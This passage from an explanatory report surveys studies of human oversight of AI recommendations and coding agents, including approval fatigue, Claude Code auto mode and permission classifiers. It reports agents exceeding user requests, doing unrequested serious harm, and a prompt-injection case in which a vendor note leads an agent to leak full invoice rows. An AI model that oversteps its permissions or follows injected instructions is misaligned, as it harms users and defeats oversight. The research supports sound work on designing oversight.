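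In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that fit their answer but would take two weeks to arrive. The participant could catch the mistake by checking the recommendation against the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

| Measure | No questions first | Questions first |
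|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was probably justified. Participants who had answered questions got recommendations that fitted their preferences, so, as one would expect, they asked for fewer changes based on taste than the other participants, whose recommendations the assistant chose at random. But the better fit doesn't explain why they accepted more recommendations that broke a stated requirement.

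Participants who answered questions were also more likely to accept a wrong recommendation unchanged if the mistake was in a part that the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it was elsewhere (43%). The questions hadn't covered the broken requirement itself, only a preference related to it. People may have felt that a topic was settled because they had discussed it, or read a paragraph less critically because it matched what they had just asked for. Zheng and colleagues note that their experiment can't separate these explanations.

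Several other measures showed no clear difference between the groups. Participants who had answered questions looked up the sources for 37% of recommendations, compared with 46% in the other group, and described the planted mistake in 30% of wrong recommendations, compared with 38%. Both differences suggest that the participants who had answered questions checked less, but they could be due to chance. Ratings of trust in the assistant didn't clearly differ either.

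The shorter review time also leaves out the time participants spent answering questions, so they may not have worked less in total. Thinking about two of the three topics beforehand may have made the recommendation quicker to read. Participants didn't have to live with the apartment or the lock, so people might check more carefully when the decision is their own.

People didn't always object when they noticed a mistake. In 162 cases, participants later said they had noticed the specific problem, but in 24% of those cases they hadn't asked the assistant to change the paragraph that contained it. Some may have misremembered what they noticed, but the result suggests that an operator can't measure how closely people check only by counting their objections.

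It is still useful for a coding agent to ask the owner whether they prefer a tidy database or a complete history. The risk comes later, when the agent proposes a plan that respects this preference but skips the backup the owner asked for at the start. The owner may be least likely to notice the missing backup if the agent has just asked a question about backups.

### Where people look

People can change what they examine without changing the total time they spend. Eye trackers can detect this because they record where on a screen a person is looking. They are convenient to use in radiology because all the evidence is in the image.

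In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas and scored them from 1 to 100. Reading time was about the same, at 30.8 seconds with the AI and 29.4 without. But with the AI, the radiologists looked directly at less of the breast, 9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%, and spent a second longer on areas that contained a lesion. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

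In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores reassured radiologists, who then moved on, while high scores prompted a second look. This is a good use of attention when the AI is right, but it would lead radiologists to look less closely at a cancer the AI had missed.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The readers' median detection rate for the 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their eyes on points in the image slightly less often, with the rate falling from 0.47 to 0.44 times per second.

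The 6% change in how often the readers' eyes settled seems too small to explain such a large drop in detection. It is also puzzling that the readers became more accurate on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, clearing 39% of them instead of 21%. If the readers had simply become less willing to call women back for more tests in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, whatever the AI did.

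A small study of chest X-rays suggests the opposite. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 images with and without boxes around possible lesions. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer on average, and their coverage of the lungs rose by 10.5 percentage points. They also found the lesion sooner, so they apparently kept looking after finding it.

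These studies may disagree partly because of the order of the sessions. Taib and colleagues' readers used the AI in the second round, while Matsumoto and colleagues' radiologists saw the boxes in the first. In both studies, people looked less in the later round, as one would expect if they had become familiar with the task or the images. Giving half the readers the AI in the first round and the other half in the second would help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of session order.

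Reviewers also differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Matsumoto and colleagues included 12 X-rays with a lesion but no box. Two of the three radiologists did slightly better on these in the session with boxes. The third, the fastest reader, got 8 right in the session without boxes and 2 in the session with them. One person and 12 images are weak evidence, but a drop like this could easily disappear in an average over all reviewers.

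A reviewer who sees a recommendation may look at a case for just as long but require less evidence before agreeing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that systems that recommend an answer lower the amount of evidence people require, while overall accuracy stays similar. For example, an analyst shown a suggested match between a suspect and a record may examine every detail and still accept a weaker resemblance than they would have without the suggestion. A timer or eye tracker would not detect this, so an operator would also need to compare which mistakes reviewers make with and without the recommendation.

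## Approving many requests in a row

How much evidence a reviewer requires also depends on earlier requests. A developer working with a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of approve-or-deny requests in a day, nearly all harmless. As a result, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

### Long watches and rare targets

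Research on this problem goes back to the Second World War, when British airmen kept missing German submarines on their radar screens. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943. In his experiments, people who watched for brief, occasional signals missed more of them after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

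People may miss more signals because they get worse at telling signals from the background, or because they start to want stronger evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate find that people often start to want stronger evidence. Researchers still dispute whether people also get worse at telling signals from the background, partly because the data look similar when someone stops looking for a while.

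People also want stronger evidence when the thing they are looking for is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from visual search experiments, such as finding weapons in luggage X-rays. People required much more evidence before reporting a target when few images contained one than when about half did, but their ability to recognize targets didn't clearly change. In such experiments, making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%. The average increase in required evidence may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger increases.

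Raising the threshold for refusing can be sensible. Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are dangerous, and that the reviewer from the running example judges both safe and dangerous requests correctly 75% of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, this reviewer would refuse 7 or 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 248 of the 990 safe ones. Only 3% of the refusals would be justified, and the agent could hardly get any work done.

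Signal detection theory, the standard model in this research, can be used to estimate how many more dangerous requests a reviewer approves when their threshold for refusing is higher. The reviewer in the second row of this table is as good as the one in the first at telling safe requests from dangerous ones, but refuses only when the evidence of danger is strong.

| Threshold for refusing | Safe requests refused | Dangerous requests caught | Chance of danger after a "yes" |
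|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 75% | 0.3% |
| Raised | 1% | 16% | 0.8% |

The chance of danger was 1% before anyone answered, so a "yes" from the reviewer with the raised threshold adds almost no information. In this model, the original threshold is best only if approving a dangerous request does 99 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. That could well be true of a command that erases a company's database, but a reviewer who has just approved 200 harmless commands may not be thinking about that difference in harm.

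Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Developers get similar feedback all day, since they approve a command and see that it worked. Most attempts to counter the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Planted errors might help reviewers of AI agents in the same way.

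Unlike a radar signal, a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. The laboratory findings therefore give a reason to expect trouble, but they don't show how much.

### Approval rates in coding agents

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier model checks whether the agent's actions are safe or dangerous, in place of the user. To explain the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users responding to manual prompts had approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

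Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node script, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. The rate alone can't establish this, because most commands probably deserve approval. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer in Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

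*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (code changes proposed for a project) from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

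Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. That argument is weak, because in the model by Chen and colleagues an ideal reasoner can also check less when advice is more reliable, and a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on anyway. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

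Developers admit to some carelessness. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said so, which isn't clearly different. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which mattered because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

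Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Fifty approvals of the same request may therefore reflect time pressure rather than the reviewer's preference.

### One dangerous command among many

Approval rates don't measure how many dangerous requests people let through. To measure this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

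| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. In the table, the testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so blocking a command whenever either of them objected would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

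Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Their vigilance seems to have declined, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on.

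The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. If they assumed the test environment was disposable, they had little reason to refuse anything in it. But knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product.

A reviewer also has to let harmless actions through, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% here. This classifier probably didn't get its result that way. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so it is worse at catching less obvious dangers than its result here suggests.

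Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, Claude had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so part of the gap could come from differences between the users or their tasks.

The tester study has a more basic limit here, because every tester saw an action the agent proposed and could approve or deny it. No group saw the same request framed neutrally, for instance as a list with "run this command" and "leave the files alone" and no sign of which one the agent favored. The study is good evidence that people review approve-or-deny prompts poorly, but it can't separate the influence of the agent's proposal from the effects of repetition, rarity and low stakes.

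Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used prompts that described an action without recommending approval. In one condition, 34 people without a software background decided whether to allow each of an assistant's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. The difference from 13.6% may not be due to the neutral wording, because Yan's participants also saw far fewer prompts, in plain language, and nearly two in five of the actions went beyond the request.

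### Why plans draw more objections

An obvious explanation for the large gap between 3% and 39% is that plans more often deserve rejection. A plan contains many choices, and the user can dislike any of them. Rejecting a plan may also just be a way to ask for another draft before the agent has done any work. The 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people catch 39% of bad plans, or even that they read plans well.

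Reviewing a plan also draws on things that users know. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The shop's owner doesn't need to read code to see from a plan that the agent has forgotten the tax audit.

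The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in the file. Even a careful reader has little reason to reject a prompt like that. Checking the details does seem to help when the prompt provides them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the code before and after a change were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without much scrutiny, including destructive commands.

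Claude Code's plans contain only the approach the agent recommends, so they endorse one answer at least as strongly as a permission prompt does. People still often reject them. A recommendation evidently doesn't prevent objections when the request is readable and the user has an opinion about it, though users might object even more if the plan listed alternatives.

### Showing the consequences of an action

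If commands are hard to judge because their effects are hidden, a better prompt might help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using requests that can look harmless on their own. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Neither the file name nor the recipient looks wrong.

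In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious. Each of four interfaces was used by 20 volunteers. One interface gave a short description of the action, and another gave its exact details. A third added the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth, which Hossain and colleagues designed, had the same facts as the log but joined the relevant events into one statement, for instance that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows. It didn't show whether this broke the user's rules.

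| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of consequences seems to have helped a little beyond that, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed to convey such a chain.

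Half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. If only 1% of 1,000 requests were dangerous and people behaved exactly as they did in the experiment, those who read the statement of consequences would catch about three more dangerous requests than those who read the short description. They would also refuse nearly 60 more legitimate requests and take almost five hours longer in total. In practice, they would probably stop reading the statements well before the end.

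The accuracy of a statement of consequences also depends on the software that writes it. In a separate test, the monitoring program behind the interface detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

### Automating the routine checks

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to stop asking people about routine actions. A sandbox, which confines the agent to a limited part of the computer, lets many commands run without a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review go further by letting a model judge the actions that a sandbox or simple rule can't settle. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with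 Auto-review than with manual approval.

Filtering can also make it easier for reviewers to take the remaining questions seriously. Suppose that one in 1,000 commands is dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 commands, it would block 89 dangerous and about 400 safe ones. If a person reviewed only the blocked commands, about 18% of them would be dangerous instead of 0.1%, so a close look would reveal a real danger much more often.

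The other 11 dangerous commands would run without anyone seeing them. People who reviewed like Anthropic's testers would let through far more, 86, but a careful reviewer might have caught some of the 11. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Users are a better source than any classifier on what they have agreed to, so automating the check removes the human's answer where it could help most.

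Users can also automate decisions themselves by setting rules in advance. In another of Yan's conditions, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but it didn't clearly save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. After adjustment, these participants blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than those who decided on every action.

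The rules themselves allowed little of the overreach. Participants with rules chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, and then approved 67% of the overreach the assistant asked them about, compared with 40% among people with no rules. So fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. Yan can't say why approval was higher, and the comparison isn't entirely fair, because people with rules saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to decide case by case.

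### Asking fewer, larger questions

Another approach is for the agent to ask for approval of a whole plan and then carry it out. This gives people fewer chances to form a habit of approving automatically, and it lets them comment on goals and scope, where users most often have something to add. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues seem to want control at this level, since they were less likely to give agents a lot of independence in planning than in any other activity.

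A plan leaves out details, however, and some dangers are only visible there. Suppose the shop's owner approves a plan to archive the inactive accounts and "remove leftover data". The agent may later decide that unused store credit counts as leftover data. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described a similar problem, in which agents stayed within their permissions but did more than people had asked. A classifier could check each command against the plan, but it would have to work out what the owner meant by "leftover data".

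Each answer also matters more when the owner approves a whole plan instead of a single command. If a recommendation sways the owner into approving a bad command, one step goes wrong and the owner has another chance to notice at the next prompt. Approval of a plan covers every step, and the agent may not ask again until it has finished.

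## Asking for the human's judgment before showing the recommendation

Whether the owner formed a view before seeing the agent's recommendation matters more when one answer covers a whole plan. An operator can arrange the exchange in three ways. In a recommendation-first order, as in Codex and Claude Code, the owner sees "Delete (Recommended)" and then answers. In a judgment-first order, the owner sees a neutral list and records "Archive", then learns that the agent favors deletion and can keep or change the answer. With separate judgments, the owner and the agent answer without seeing each other's choice, and a rule fixed in advance settles the outcome, such as deleting the accounts only if both chose "Delete".

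Hiding the recommendation until the owner has made a judgment should prevent several of the effects described so far. Before seeing it, the owner can't copy it, drift toward it, or take it as a reason to leave the order history unopened. The log can also record the owner's initial judgment and any changes made after seeing the recommendation.

An approve-or-deny request reveals what the agent wants to do. To get the human's judgment first, the agent would have to ask what should happen to the accounts and show the command only after the human answers.

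### Judging defendants with wrong advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the order of judgment and recommendation with 150 people in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases with seven witness statements, which pointed either to guilt or to innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

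One group saw the AI's rating first and could confirm or modify it. They then gave their own verdict with the rating off the screen. The other group did the same two steps in reverse order. These are the results for the third case, where the AI was wrong.

| Step | AI's rating first | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict was right (rating off the screen) | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Right after confirming or modifying the rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

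The large gap in the top row is between people who had seen a wrong rating and people who had seen none. It is good evidence that wrong advice does harm even after it is no longer on screen. Only the bottom row tests whether answering first protects people from advice they see later, and the difference there could easily be due to chance. In the judgment-first group, the share who were right fell from 66.2% to 43.2% once they saw the wrong rating.

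Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong rating, but another 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. An owner who had firmly chosen "Archive" might likewise switch to "not sure" on learning that the agent disagrees. An operator who counted only accepted recommendations would miss these partial shifts.

A second experiment gave 260 people nine cases with clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. Wrong ratings again moved verdicts, by about ten points. But when participants confirmed or modified the AI's rating, the order again made no clear difference. About 30% of each group got all three wrongly rated cases right.

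Most of the benefit of this order therefore comes from the answer the human gives before seeing the recommendation. An operator who overwrites it with the answer given afterward may gain very little.

### Cognitive forcing

Asking for an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which adds a step at the moment of decision to interrupt quick, habitual thinking. Checklists and enforced pauses are others. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds with 199 online workers. The workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and swap it for one that was similar in taste but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

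In the ordinary designs, workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Depending on the forcing design, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Choice of ingredient when the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
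| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that workers lost because of the AI's mistakes. Over all the questions, though, workers found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Forcing helped them resist wrong suggestions but presumably also made them miss some right ones, much as extra time did in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues.

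The three forcing designs didn't clearly differ, so this isn't evidence that answering first works better than the other two. A pause or a button might work as well, though neither would give the operator a record of the person's judgment before they saw the recommendation.

Workers found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones, and they handled wrong suggestions best in the designs they liked and trusted least. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among workers who said they enjoy hard thinking. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The workers who gained most were also the ones who liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

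### Radiologists who rarely changed their answers

Professionals may react differently from online workers because they have settled ways of reaching a decision. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

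The final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings when radiologists saw its output from the start and on 89% when they answered first. Overall agreement is a poor measure here because the AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked nothing would also have matched it 89% of the time. Radiologists reported 71% of the flagged findings when they saw the AI's output from the start and 65% when they answered first. Most of this difference came from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health.

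The 60% cutoff lets us separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the score. Scores of 59% and 60% mean nearly the same thing, but only the second came with a red triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by about 24 percentage points at the cutoff. Among those who answered first, it jumped by 11 points. The flag probably didn't cause much of this smaller jump, because these radiologists hardly changed their answers after seeing it. The findings above the cutoff may have been easier to spot. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the flag's effect than the full 24 points. As with the bail recommendation in Kentucky, the label had an effect on experts' decisions beyond that of the prediction it was based on.

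This influence barely affected accuracy. Radiologists were 91% accurate when they saw the AI's output at once and 90% accurate when they gave their own judgment first, compared with 94% for the AI alone. On the findings with the most reliable answers, radiologists who saw the output at once did slightly better than those who judged first when the AI was right, and slightly worse when it was wrong.

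The radiologists who answered first revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI. The interface may partly explain this. Every finding started as "no", so some of the first answers may have been defaults that nobody had considered. An operator who wants a real first judgment should leave all the options unselected at the start.

Answering first didn't take longer, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but it felt slower. Radiologists who answered first rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who didn't. They also called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few people that difference could be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis is tiring in the same way as an interruption.

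### Physicians who did change their answers

Physicians in a later trial took the second step much more seriously. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians diagnose written cases in the winter of 2024–25. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's, list the disagreements and criticize both. Of the 70, 27 consulted the AI before answering, and the other 43 wrote down their answers first.

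| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most for treatment, physicians scored 8.9% higher when the AI went first.

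When the AI went second, the physicians' scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. They may have revised more than the radiologists because they received a written critique of their reasoning and could discuss it with the AI, whereas the radiologists received a score and a red triangle. Nearly all the physicians enjoyed using the system in either order, though people who volunteer for a trial of AI probably already like it.

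The trial also found that the AI's output leaned toward the physician's answers when it received them first, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and the 3% is surprisingly low for physicians who could read the AI's list before writing their own. Still, a coding agent can easily avoid this risk by finalizing its recommendation before it receives the owner's answer, so that their agreement can count as evidence. If it reads "Archive" first and then recommends archiving, the operator can't tell whether it had an independent reason to.

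The order sometimes makes no difference. Fogliato and colleagues mention their earlier experiment in which online participants predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Whether participants saw the algorithm's prediction before or after giving a first answer affected neither their accuracy nor how far they followed the prediction. A similar experiment by other researchers found a small gain from answering first.

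### Attachment to one's own first answer

A person who has recorded an answer can become attached to it. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people stay with a choice they have put effort into and look for evidence that supports it. People also tend to regret a decision more if they reversed it, even when reversing it improved the result.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews, to measure how often people change their answer when an AI disagrees. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right, and kept their own right answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. The second figure is high mainly because people rejected most advice, whether it was right or wrong.

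The 34% reflects a general caution about advice as well as attachment to a first answer, because people recorded a judgment and then went straight on to see the AI's in only three of the datasets. In three others, they returned to the same cases in a later phase or session. In the remaining four, different people worked with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues had to infer the adoption rates by comparing the groups.

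In the running example, the reviewer and the system disagree on 35 of 100 questions. The system is right on 20 of these, and at these rates the reviewer switches to its answer on 34% of them, or 6.8. The system is wrong on the other 15, and the reviewer switches on 20% of them, or 3. The final answers are then right 78.8% of the time, which is better than the reviewer's 75% alone but worse than the 80% from copying every recommendation.

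The result is more encouraging for an operator who wants to know what the reviewer thinks, because the final answers still carry 0.103 bits of independent information per question, compared with 0.123 for the first answers. Storing both gives the operator 0.129 bits, since whether the reviewer changes their answer helps predict whether the system is right. When the two disagree, the system is right in 69% of the cases where the reviewer gives way and 52% of the cases where the reviewer doesn't.

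Asking for the human's judgment first assumes that people put as much care into that answer as they would if it were the only one. A reviewer who knows that the recommendation will appear next might enter anything to get to it.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

If people are poor at deciding when to give way, an operator can leave that decision to somebody else. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

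1. A human and the AI answer separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second human answers, also without seeing the AI's choice, and that answer decides.

In the shop, the owner might choose "Archive" while the agent chooses "Delete". The bookkeeper would then get the same neutral list and decide.

Let p be the accuracy of each human and q the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all of them make their errors independently. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways, and their probabilities add up:

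accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

In the first term, the first human and the AI are both right. In the second, the human is right, the AI is wrong, and the second human sides with the first. In the third, the first human is wrong, the AI is right, and the second human sides with the AI. In the running example, p is 0.75 and q is 0.80:

0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

0.75 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.1125

0.25 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.15

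Overall, the tree is right 86.25% of the time. The first human and the AI disagree on 35% of questions, so each question takes 1.35 human answers on average.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, compares this with a majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. If each reviewer is right 75% of the time, the vote would be right 84.4% of the time and need an average of about 2.4 human answers per question.

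The tree also changes which mistakes get through. Suppose again that all 100 recommendations are to delete something.

| Procedure | Final accuracy | Wrong deletions stopped (of 20) | Right deletions stopped (of 80) | Human answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer's own answer decides | 75% | 15 | 20 | 1 |
| Judgment first, then revision | 78.8% | 12 | 13.2 | 1 |
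| Hybrid confirmation tree | 86.25% | 11.25 | 5 | 1.35 |

The tree is the most accurate because it removes three quarters of the false alarms, but it also loses a quarter of the good catches. If a wrong deletion does three times as much harm as a needless archiving, the tree prevents a net 28.75 units of harm, compared with 25 for the reviewer's own answer. The two are equal when a wrong deletion is four times as harmful. If it is more harmful than that, the operator would do better to let a single objection block the deletion, with no tie-breaker to overrule it.

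An operator can also adjust the tree by changing when the AI outputs "Delete". In the extreme case, the AI always outputs "Archive", and the tree deletes something only if both humans choose to. Berger and colleagues note that a vote among people can't be adjusted this way, because it is hard to train people to make one kind of mistake less often than another.

### How the tree does on real decisions

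Across the ten datasets, the tree was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 5.3. It did better in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The first human and the AI disagreed, and so needed a tie-breaker, in 22–49% of cases, although the lowest rate in a supplementary table is 20%.

In the three datasets where people answered first and could then revise, the tree's advantage was between 4.6 and 5.8 points. The datasets cover different tasks and different people, and one of the three estimates is very uncertain. But they suggest that having people answer first and then letting them revise leaves much of the AI's value unused.

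The people who were least accurate alone gained most from the tree, which beat advice by 8 points for them and by 1.9 points for the most accurate. But the tree did worse than advice when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, so Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the best and busiest experts for breaking ties.

The tree has a serious weakness when the AI is wrong. In those cases, the tree was right 11.9 percentage points less often than people with advice and 17.2 points less often than people working alone. When the AI was right, the tree beat people with advice by 10.4 points. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. For an operator whose main purpose is to catch the system's mistakes, the losses may well outweigh the gains.

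This happens because humans and AI find many of the same cases hard. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the ties where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of the ties where it was wrong. If human and AI errors were independent, these two rates would be the same. Even when one person has noticed an AI's mistake, the case may still be hard enough that the tie-breaker misses it.

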